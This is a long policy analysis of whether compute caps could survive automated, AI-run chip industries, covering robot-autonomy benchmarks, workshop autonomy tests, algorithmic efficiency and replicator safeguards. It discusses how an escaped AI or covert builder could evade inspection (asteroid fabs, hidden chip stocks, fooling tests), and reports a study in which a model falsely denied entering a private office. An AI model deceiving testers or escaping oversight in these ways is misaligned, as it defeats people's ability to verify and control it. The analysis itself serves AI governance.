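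Analogue networks avoid much of this arithmetic, but they need a physical part for each parameter. A factory that made a million parts a day would take about 190 years to build a 70-billion-parameter model. It could build a million-parameter network in a day, and a network of that size can recognise simple objects or guide a gripper.

A space industry could use a few capable chips from Earth to direct many crude machines, and grow until it could make its own chips.

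The first chips from a plant on an asteroid could be as crude as those of the late 1990s. Matching 16 H100s with such chips would take about 3 megawatts, which about a hectare of solar panels in constant sunlight could supply. An evader would struggle to hide a chip plant on Earth for the years it would need to make that many chips, but would not have to hide one on an asteroid, because nobody could get there quickly to shut it down.

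### Launch sites as a control point

Nobody has yet made a processor away from Earth. In July 2026 the American company Besxar, which wants to make semiconductor materials in space, sent wafer samples to an altitude of about 71 miles on a rocket booster. The flight lasted 11 minutes, according to Semiconductor Today's *Besxar completes inaugural flight with SpaceX*. Its purpose was to test whether the containers could keep the wafers clean, a very early step towards a chip factory. Metzger and colleagues' plan for lunar industry doesn't include locally made chips until the fifth of six generations of equipment.

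Launch sites will probably remain a useful control point into the late 2030s. Better AI could shorten the design work, but machines would still have to land, build a chip plant and learn to run it. Until they do, every processor in space will have passed through a factory and a launch site on Earth, where inspectors can count it and fit it with a licence that expires.

To keep that advantage, a cap would also have to cover launches of chipmaking equipment. The NASA study of a self-copying lunar factory estimated the chip plant's mass at only 7 tonnes. That estimate is rough, but it is far below the 100 tonnes or more that Starship is intended to carry. Officials who checked only for finished AI chips could let through the equipment to make them in space, which would make later checks useless.

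Once a plant on the Moon or an asteroid can make chips, its owner no longer needs to launch any. Other states could ask to visit under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, but the journey to an asteroid may take years, and an industry that doubles every year grows fourfold during a two-year trip. It is also unclear who would have to act on what the visitors found, because Article VIII gives jurisdiction over a launched object to the state that registered it, and a computer made from asteroid rock was never launched.

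## What do tests of physical autonomy measure, and what have they found?

A chip plant that inspectors can't reach, whether in a secret building or on an asteroid, would depend on machines that work with little or no human help. Physical autonomy is the ability to design, build, operate and maintain machines without human hands or direction. In tests during 2026, AI systems designed working robots and operated others with mixed success. The tests provide much less evidence about building and maintenance, which matter more to a hidden site because a design is a file that can be copied, while every machine has to be built and repaired separately.

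### Designing machines

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI coding agents, language models that write and run their own programs, could design small robots. Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a wall, a rope or a seesaw, at one of three levels of difficulty. The agents chose from about 3,000 plastic bricks, gears, motors and other parts, and could add one 3D-printed part of their own. They also wrote a program that ran the motors on a fixed timetable, without sensor feedback.

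The agents tried 12,774 different robots in simulation, and the researchers built 135 real ones. Of the designs that passed in simulation, 66% also crossed the real obstacle. The last column of the table shows the product of the two success rates.

| Difficulty | Tasks passed in simulation | Passes that held in reality | Tasks solved in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 98% | 77% | 75% |
| Level 2 | 70% | 68% | 48% |
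| Level 3 | 48% | 42% | 20% |

These results came from a simulator that one of the agents had already corrected. Fifteen designs passed in the first version, which relied on published data about the parts, but none of them crossed a real obstacle in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and long frames sagged. The agent asked the researchers for measurements, and one showed that a connecting pin held less than a fifth of the load set in the simulator. The agent then adjusted the simulator until it matched videos of real runs.

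Videos also helped the agents improve their designs. After the agents watched their robots fail at the two easier levels and redesigned them, the share of passes in simulation that held up in reality rose from 73% to 93% at those levels. Each new robot faced the same obstacle that had defeated the old one, so the agents can correct a failure they have seen but might not foresee a new one.

People assembled every robot, which took about 240 hours including repairs and testing. The team recorded 461 videos of real runs. Even if every run had lasted a full minute, the robots would have run for less than eight hours in total, so each hour of running took more than 30 hours of human work. The agents had no reason to make assembly easy, and the median successful design used 2.6 times as many pieces as the one with the fewest for the same task. The results are good evidence that AI can design simple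 machines, but they don't show that robots could build them.

The agents also struggled to combine abilities in one machine. When Nehme and colleagues asked them for a single robot that could cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, none produced one that crossed more than six. A workshop could use a different machine for each job, but every extra kind of machine adds parts the workshop must make or buy.

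In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), 21 models designed robots for simulated fights in which each robot tries to push the other off a raised platform 15 metres wide. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 1,539, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 1,310. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Astra should take about 79% of the points when the two meet.

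Fifteen of the 21 models did best when the organisers' software tested each design and gave them the results. Few did best when they ran their own experiments in a simulated workshop, partly because robots that succeeded in those experiments could still fail in the tournament. A model in charge of a real workshop would also have to devise its own experiments. Tiwary and colleagues caution that their ratings measure design in simulation, not real-world robotic ability. That difference can be large, as the 15 designs that failed in *RoboBuilder* show.

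AI systems still struggle to predict how a whole machine will behave under load. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 51 simulated robotics tasks. One task was to design a wheeled base that could carry any of several robot arms while the arm reached for points on a shelf. Most designs passed the structural checks, but all nine models in the comparison scored zero for stability with the least favourable arm. The strongest models led the others by a wide margin at interpreting camera images and reacting to them, but by much less in mechanical design.

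### Building and operating machines

Robots have made less progress in assembly than AI agents have in design. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed what autonomous robots could do in February in *Where Autonomy Works*. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, a job much like repairing a server. In furniture assembly, the most advanced robot held planks in place while a person drove in the screws. Robots did better at single steps. For example, the battery maker CATL claimed its humanoids plugged flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability. Nvidia and Foxconn's robots have since begun plugging cables into test trays for AI servers.

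Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, a test in which an AI agent controls a simulated robot that must build more than 50 structures out of blocks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the simple ones. Since blocks need no screws, cables or adjustment, even a perfect score would leave most of the work of building a server untested.

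*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is the broadest recent test of how well AI can operate a robot. General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then made ten scored attempts in unfamiliar rooms.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Success depended heavily on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, the task closest to factory work. But in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A site without staff would need robots that can do every necessary job, so the robots' weakest skill would matter more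 than their average performance.

Results also depend on how a model controls the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which models directed each movement of a simulated arm. The best model completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. Models did far better when they supervised a controller already trained to move the arm, although the controller did better still without supervision. Newer models had closed most of that gap, and they improved results on tasks the controller could not do alone.

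Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models worked out each movement. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, whereas the models could give only one every few seconds. Such slow control could be acceptable for a fixed arm at a hidden site, but a walking robot would fall over unless a faster controller kept it upright.

Models built for robots do better in factories. When Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November, it reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed said warehouse robots already exceed 99% success and may reach 99.9%.

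A robot that picks up one part every 30 seconds fails about every 12 minutes at a 96% success rate, but about every eight hours at 99.9%. If the robot can't correct its own mistakes, someone has to stay beside it at 96%, while one visit per shift would be enough at 99.9%.

### Maintenance and long unattended running

None of these tests scores robots on keeping machines working for weeks. The closest results come from single tasks and short demonstrations. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running an earlier Google DeepMind model succeeded in 92% of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of attempts at screwing one in. If the two results are independent, the robot would change a bulb on the first try about a third of the time.

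One household task is weak evidence, but it suggests that robots may be able to strip servers for parts before they can service them reliably, because servicing requires putting machines back together as well as taking them apart.

Unattended runs have been short. Rivière and Denain highlight an uncut video in which a humanoid from the American company Figure sorted packages for an hour. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, and the robot worked at about a quarter of a person's speed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require states to update their registers of chips at least every 90 days. A workshop would have to run for 2,160 hours to get through that period without help, more than 2,000 times as long as the robot in the video.

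It is generally harder for a robot than for a software agent to become reliable through practice. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that someone may have to put the objects back after each attempt. Grippers also wear and measurements drift while the robot is learning, and restoring an earlier version of its software does not repair anything it has broken.

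*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically resets the scene and checks each result, so that coding agents can improve real robots with little human effort. Wear is harder to handle because the robots would have to replace their own worn parts. The modular robots of Wyder and colleagues replaced a module that had lost power, but an operator controlled them from a keyboard.

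### Copying files and copying hardware

Most research on whether AI systems can replicate themselves concerns software. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might help AI systems escape human control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

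Only two of the studies dealt with autonomous replication. They gave weak, conflicting evidence on whether models could do it, so Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "speculative", their lowest grade. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The review covers only models available by mid-2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

Even a clear result showing that a model can copy itself would reveal little about whether it can make hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer an exact copy in about two minutes. But the copy needs an existing computer to run on, and if both copies share the same chips, each gets about half the computing power. Building another server means making processors, memory, circuit boards and power supplies,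 and an advanced wafer alone takes weeks or months to process in a fab.

A model could still weaken a cap by copying itself from a monitored site to hidden chips. But a model's failure to copy itself would not show that it can't build or repair hardware. It might still run a robot workshop well, and an owner who wanted more copies could install them.

A test of hardware replication would have to check whether machines can build more machines. The 2026 tests did not require any robot to attempt even the NASA team's phase A, which starts from finished parts.

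### Scoring an imaginary workshop

Cotra's proposal to track how many people an AI population still needs would work for a single site too. For a compute cap, it would also help to know how long the site can run alone, how many faults it can repair, how many of its parts it can make, and how well it keeps running when supplies run out.

Suppose testers examine a workshop where 20 robots and machine tools service AI servers and make spare parts. For 30 days, people help as needed while the testers record every fault and every hour of human work, including remote control. The testers then lock the doors and wait until output falls by half. After restarting the workshop, they remove its stock of bearings without warning and watch for another 30 days.

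| Measure | Result | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours per machine hour | 60 human hours for 12,000 machine hours, or 0.005 | 0.95 |
| Time to failure without help | 9 days, against a target of 90 | 0.10 |
| Share of hardware faults repaired | 30 of 40 | 0.75 |
| Closure, by kinds of part | 124 of 200 | 0.62 |
| Recovery from an unplanned shortage | 40% of normal output for 10 days, then 90% for 20 days | 0.73 |

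The first score compares the workshop with one run by people. If human staff would need 1,200 hours to do the same work with the same machines, the score is 1 − 60 ÷ 1,200 = 0.95. The last score is the average output during the shortage, or (10 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.9) ÷ 30 = 0.73.

A simple average of the five scores is 0.63, which overstates the autonomy of a workshop that fails after nine days alone. The geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores, is 0.50. But officials would learn more from the separate scores, since each affects a different part of a cap.

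The share of faults repaired determines how fast a hidden stock of chips shrinks. If 20% of the chips would fail each year without repair, fixing three-quarters of those failures cuts the annual loss to 5%, and the stock lasts about four times as long.

The number of human hours a site needs determines how many people might report it. Supplying 1,200 hours in a month would take seven or eight full-time workers, while one part-time worker could supply 60. Time to failure matters most where nobody can visit. Equipment that fails after nine days without a visit could be kept running in a hidden city workshop by one discreet visit a week, but in orbit it would fail after those nine days.

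For closure, the list of parts that the workshop can't make is more useful than the score, because officials can stop the workshop only by withholding something on that list. The list here has 76 kinds of parts. Officials have little control if these are all common items such as screws and cable ties, but a good deal if they include the robots' processors. The shortage test then shows whether the workshop could redesign its machines to do without a withheld part or find a substitute.

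### How such a test could mislead

A repair test could make a site look more independent than it is if it counts faults that software can fix. In Cao and colleagues' second-hand cluster, resets and restarts fixed 50 of 58 incidents, so software alone would have scored 86% for repair without anyone replacing a part. The repair score should therefore count only faults that need physical work.

Knowing the disturbances in advance would also raise scores. A workshop owner who knows that the testers will remove the bearings can stockpile or redesign them beforehand. In a study by Ma and colleagues, agents scored lower on official tests with disturbances they had never seen than they had during development, by 19 points in one set of tasks and 41 in another.

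Testers would also need their own cameras and meters, because the AI system's account of events may be false. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models that controlled a simulated robot. In one scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But a test that relied on the system's own logs could miss faults and human help.

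Tests can also miss human work done during training. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model trained on the recordings then performs the task alone. Testers should record these training hours separately because they are needed only once, and an evader who obtained the trained model would not have to repeat them.

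### What laboratories' safety frameworks track

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some of the main thresholds concern work on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. *RE-Bench* (2025) notes that frontier safety policies also single out the automation of AI research. A model could become much better at running a workshop without coming closer to either threshold.

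Regulation has a similar gap. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's code for general-purpose models names four systemic risks that developers must assess, including loss of control. Their review covers eight properties, including autonomous replication, deception and self-preservation, but none concerns making or repairing hardware. A developer could therefore test for all eight and still know nothing about a model's physical autonomy.

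Physical tests matter even for companies that don't sell robots, because physical skills can improve along with general ability. Berman and colleagues found that a chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, pick up a plate and put it on a stove. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add that models that behave well in written scenarios may behave much worse when they control a robot in the same situations. A framework that relied on written tests could therefore underestimate both what a model can do with machines and how dangerous it might be.

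*RE-Bench* compares AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at the same research tasks. A physical test could follow this model by having a human team run the workshop first, which would replace the assumed 1,200 hours with a measured figure.

Physical autonomy might also be easier to test realistically than some other dangerous abilities. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. But testers could create real faults and shortages in a locked workshop, and cut its power if anything went wrong.

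The main practical difficulty is that a 90-day run could easily finish after a newer model had replaced the one under test. A framework could require a short test of repairs and shortages before each release and a full run perhaps once a year.

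## Could a compute cap stop such a system from being built in the first place?

No AI system tested in 2026 showed that it could keep a workshop running for three months without people, let alone a chip factory. Defenders of compute caps can build an argument on this. If the machines that would defeat a cap need better AI, and better AI needs a training run that the cap forbids, a cap adopted in time would never have to face those machines. The argument has three premises:

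- Running a chip industry without people takes AI more capable than any that exists when the cap begins.
- Training such AI takes more compute than the cap allows.
- The cap works, so nobody trains above it.

If all three are true, the machines never appear. The argument is not circular, because it assumes only that the cap works at the start, while people still run every chip factory. In each later year without better AI, inspectors still face the same kinds of factories and data centres, so the cap can keep working.

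Scher and colleagues rely on the same order of events in their draft agreement. They want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards officials would need more invasive measures to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

### What existing models could be trained to do

The premise that such a system needs better AI than exists today is well supported for a complete chip industry. Binder, whose growth estimates are among the fastest, thinks current AI is not close to replacing every worker. The premise is weaker for repair and scavenging, which mostly involve swapping standard parts. A hidden site could use machines that do only those jobs, and today's AI might be good enough to run them.

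Existing models could also improve at physical work after a cap began, because the draft agreement allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters could learn from about 240 billion more tokens. If a robot's camera images and movements produced 1,000 tokens a second, that many tokens would cover about 67,000 hours of robot work. Twenty robots running day and night would need more than four months to record that much, so a workshop would probably run short of recordings before it reached the compute limit.

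Inspectors would have to approve any such run above 10^22 FLOP, but they might have little reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues make exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars, and a robot that repairs servers could appear to qualify too. Runs of this size would also have to use methods from an approved list, but MIRI expects the list to include all the major known methods by default.

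The cap would still remove one source of progress. In Anthropic's robot tests, newer general-purpose models were better at supervising a robot arm, and a ban on large training runs would slow such improvements. Robots could keep improving through better hardware, more recordings and equipment designed for them, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to run a fab.

### Limits on training and limits on use

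A training cap does not limit inference, which means running a finished model. MIRI says it would be "fair game" to run today's models under its proposed agreement. The limit on unmonitored chips restricts hidden inference only slightly. Eight H100s can produce about 20,000 tokens a second from a 70-billion-parameter model, so the 16 allowed without monitoring could produce about 40,000. If supervising a robot took 50 tokens a second, that would be enough for 800 robots.

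A government could do far more, and do it openly. It could automate its chip factories with existing models run in monitored data centres, without breaking the training cap. The holdings cap would not stop it, because the chips would be on the register. A production cap would not stop it either, because that only limits how many chips a factory makes, regardless of how many people work there.

The draft restricts research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Officials could argue that automating a fab has this effect, since it removes the employees who might report a violation. But MIRI admits that it has not yet precisely defined restricted research, and chipmakers automate their plants for ordinary commercial reasons.

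Two proposals from November 2026 would limit what AI companies use their compute for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log all its computing work and have auditors check the log. In their example, the share of compute used to make AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for sorting the work and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

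Such limits would catch research split into many small experiments, which a training cap misses. They would do little about factory automation, because Westover and Sheffield leave narrow product development unrestricted. A company could also count running an existing model in a customer's fab as serving that customer.

### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

The premise about training compute becomes weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model and fitted the equation

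capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reach the same score with e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times less compute each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement, depending on which Llama family they used. When they tracked the models with the best methods rather than those with the highest scores, their central estimate was ninefold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

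The time until a capped run can match a larger run of today is

years = log(compute needed today ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, then in about 2.6 years 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^26 today. AI that could run a chip industry might need much more than 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, so the table includes larger runs. All its figures assume a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

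| Compute needed today | Gain of 1.5 times a year | 3 times | 6 times | 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 11 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 23 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 4.2 years |

The top row matters more since Anthropic published details of its own training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and calls this bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. At the sixfold rate, a 10^24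 FLOP run would match a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP 1.9 years later.

Higher caps are less likely to stop such a system. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would allow training runs more than ten times as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models. Even if an automated chip industry needed AI that takes 10^28 FLOP to train today, a 10^27 FLOP run could produce that AI about 1.3 years from now at the sixfold rate.

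The best evidence for a slower decline comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. They attribute most of the progress to two changes that help more as runs get larger. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

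Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A method might save 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. Under a 10^24 cap, nobody could get its full benefit, and researchers might discard it after small tests showed little benefit.

This helps defenders, but less than the 1.5-fold figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters. A run of 10^24 FLOP is vastly larger than theirs, and many of the gains that need scale are already available at that size. Their results still give good reason to expect slower progress once runs stop growing, so the sixfold rate is probably too high for a world with a strict cap. We don't know how much too high, because the field has never worked under such a cap.

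### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues don't expect a fixed limit to last by itself. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because AI could still improve through algorithms if only chips were limited. Chip limits would not stop much of this research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that half of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would have been possible with only eight H100s. MIRI concludes from the same work that its own chip controls would block only about a third of such innovations.

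MIRI argues for restricting research on the grounds that few people can do it. Top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. Inspectors could interview researchers and work inside their companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear plant. The list of approved methods would also stop a secret project from testing a new algorithm in a large run on monitored chips.

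If algorithmic progress slowed to a third of its current rate, a sixfold yearly gain would become about 1.8-fold, and 10^24 FLOP would take nearly eight years to match what 10^26 FLOP can do today, instead of 2.6 years. That would be a large improvement, but the assumed slowdown is a guess. One breakthrough could also undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

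AI systems that do AI research are a bigger problem. MIRI's author wrote that, as far as they knew, AI was not yet driving progress, and that verification would be harder if it were. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish now says that AI is taking on more research into algorithms, and that progress could therefore speed up even without much larger training runs. Existing models could do this research through ordinary inference, which the draft permits. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model that is improving a training algorithm from one that is writing other software, and they could not rely on interviews or whistleblowers to do so.

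Governments may also be unwilling to monitor algorithmic research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that such monitoring is not common, largely because of political and practical difficulties.

### Lowering the limits and acting early

Officials could lower the limits as methods improve. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change them immediately in an emergency, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. This process is fast enough to keep up with ordinary progress if the two governments agree.

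The limit on chips would have to fall too, and it starts low. Scher and colleagues calculate that with a threefold yearly gain, the size at which a group of chips must be monitored also shrinks threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would be about five after one year and about one after two and a half. At the sixfold rate, it would fall to about one H100 in a year and a half. It would soon cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. *The Closing Window* also says that compute controls would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

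Lower limits also affect more companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time, whereas an effective cap would have to be lowered over time.

Even rules much milder than a cap already face political opposition. According to IT之家, Anthropic has argued since June for setting the threshold for regulating large developers' models at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, because the higher threshold can miss capable models. In October, the investor David Sacks objected that a bill with the lower threshold would eventually affect most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A ban at 10^24 FLOP that became several times stricter every year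 would meet far more resistance.

Defenders can reply that the cap on chip holdings is a second safeguard, but its strength depends on how many chips stay hidden. MIRI's author guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. An owner with 10,000 in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half months, enough to train most of this year's Claude models. Many of the hidden chips would probably have different owners, which would make such a run harder to organise. But the premise that nobody trains above the cap still depends on how well the search finds those chips.

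All these measures would work better if governments adopted them early. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that AI hardware will spread, the supply chain will loosen and AI will speed up its own development. In November 2025, they judged that their agreement would be technically sufficient if it began then. A year of sixfold progress since would let a training run at their limit do what previously took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Companies have also released stronger models that no later cap could remove.

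### An escaped AI and a deliberate builder

The argument that a compute cap could prevent an automated industry is much stronger when the danger is an AI system escaping its owners' control and building the industry for itself than when a government or company builds it on purpose. Debates about caps often treat these two dangers as one.

An escaped system would start without factories or legal access to chips, and anyone who discovered it would try to shut it down. It would have to coordinate mines, fabs and power stations using robots, or people it had persuaded, paid or threatened. That would take AI well beyond today's, so the premise about ability probably holds. The premise that training such a system would exceed the cap is weaker, because developers might train one within the cap as methods improve, perhaps without realising how capable it was. Restricting research and lowering the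 cap over time directly address this problem and could delay it for years.

A government that automates on purpose has engineers, land, electricity and legal authority. It can give existing models and specialised machines the jobs they do well and leave the rest to a few trusted people, so it doesn't need AI that can run everything. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when full self-sufficiency will arrive, but both think production with a small number of human helpers could come well before it. The premise about ability fails in this case because defeating the cap does not require an industry without people. A fab with 50 loyal engineers would be enough if it could make undeclared chips and none of the 50 reported it. This could happen even if the premise about training compute remained true for decades.

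A company could do the same, although its government would usually have to protect it or be unaware of it. The company would also have a commercial reason to start, since skilled workers are scarce. Most of the necessary machinery might therefore come from firms that did not intend to break a cap.

MIRI would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the agreement and forbid members' citizens to help them with banned research. A country that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and other dangerous assets, and would face sanctions, sabotage or worse if it raced ahead with AI development. These measures could work well against a country with few chips and no fabs, but they would be weaker against a major chipmaking country that had automated its supply chain while a member, because it would need less from other countries by the time it left.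 To prevent that, members would have to agree on how far each of them may automate its chip factories, and limits on training, holdings and output do not cover this.

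## Which limits could still hold when chips can no longer be counted?

States could agree to limit how far they automate their chip factories, which would regulate the machines that make chips instead of the chips. Engineers worked out ways to control self-copying machines long before anyone proposed a compute cap, and most of these methods don't require inspectors to know how many machines exist. Lawmakers and AI companies have since proposed limits on what AI systems can do. Governments could also control the tools, materials, energy and land that a chip industry needs.

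### Safeguards for self-copying machines

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, began drafting guidelines for self-copying machines at a workshop in February 1999. The guidelines were meant for microscopic machines that would build products with molecular precision. The June 2000 version says that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment", and lists design features that would prevent it. Nobody has built these microscopic machines, but most of the rules would apply just as well to a factory.

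*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as one that contains both the equipment to build a device like itself and the instructions for doing so, along with the means to carry them out. A safeguard can work by keeping either the equipment or the instructions out of the machine, because a machine that lacks either one can't multiply alone.

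Ralph Merkle helped to develop the broadcast architecture. As he and Freitas describe it, a central computer keeps the plans and sends each step to many simple constructors, which carry it out and store nothing. Von Neumann's self-copying machine, by contrast, carried a full description of itself. Living cells work in a similar way to the broadcast design, with the nucleus sending chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes. The constructors can be smaller because they need no memory for plans. The operator can switch them all to a new product at once, and they stop working if the signal stops.

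A modern version would be a fleet of robots controlled by an AI model in a monitored data centre. Switching off the model would stop every robot, no matter how many there were or where their chips came from.

The scheme fails if the constructors can remember or plan. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, points out that saving memory no longer matters much, since even a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi has a gigabyte. A constructor with a memory stick could record the signal during one full cycle and replay it later. Encrypting the signal would not prevent this, because the machine has to decrypt each command before its motors can act on it. A capable AI system wouldn't need a recording, since it could write its own instructions. Robot makers also have a good reason to put the controlling computer inside the robot, since a walking robot needs commands faster than today's large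 models can give them.

### Designed dependence

The other approach is to design a machine to depend on a "vitamin", a part it has to import. Foresight's guidelines suggest a fuel or component that doesn't exist in nature. Freitas and Merkle give the example of gut bacteria that researchers engineered without the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it.

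The company Zyvex combined both approaches in a plan for tiny robotic arms that would assemble more arms. The number of arms would grow exponentially, but their parts, power and control signals would come from outside.

Designed dependence costs an honest owner fairly little. Freitas and Merkle quote a formula for how much a partly self-sufficient system can produce from its imports:

output per unit imported = 1 ÷ (1 − closure)

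where closure is the share of its own needs that the system supplies. At 90% closure, each imported tonne yields ten tonnes of machinery, and at 99% it yields a hundred. The same formula shows how far a hidden stockpile would go. An evader with ten tonnes of hoarded parts and 99% closure could build 1,000 tonnes of machinery before running out.

A factory will depend on a part for longer if the part is hard to replace. It needs advanced chips because nothing else does their job and very few companies can make them. It would need a licensed control box only because a designer had wired one in, and a capable engineer, human or AI, could bypass it. Officials would therefore do better to guard parts that are hard to make than to add parts the factory doesn't otherwise need.

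### Counters and copying errors

A designer can also limit how many times a machine copies itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a counter that cuts the machine's power line after a set number of copies, and an expiry date that permanently disables copying. They note that a cap on generations is not enough unless each machine can make only a limited number of copies. If each machine may make b copies and the line may run for G generations, the total is

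1 + b + b² + … + b^G

If each machine makes two copies of itself, one machine becomes 63 after five generations. If each makes ten, it becomes 111,111. Without a limit on copies per machine, an owner can make even a single generation as large as they like.

Copying errors could remove such a limit, because the counter is part of the description that each machine copies. The description of NASA's lunar factory would take 272 billion bits. If one bit in 10^15 were copied wrongly, about one copy in 3,700 would contain an error, so the first twelve doublings would probably produce at least one faulty copy. Most errors would do nothing or ruin the new machine. But an error that disabled the counter would start a line of machines with no limit, which would eventually outnumber all the others.

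Foresight's remedy is to encrypt the description so that any error scrambles it. A faulty copy then can't build anything, so small changes can't accumulate as they do in evolution. Freitas and Merkle consider a replicator "inherently safe" only if it cannot evolve and does not compete with living things for resources. They want national and international law to ban all other kinds.

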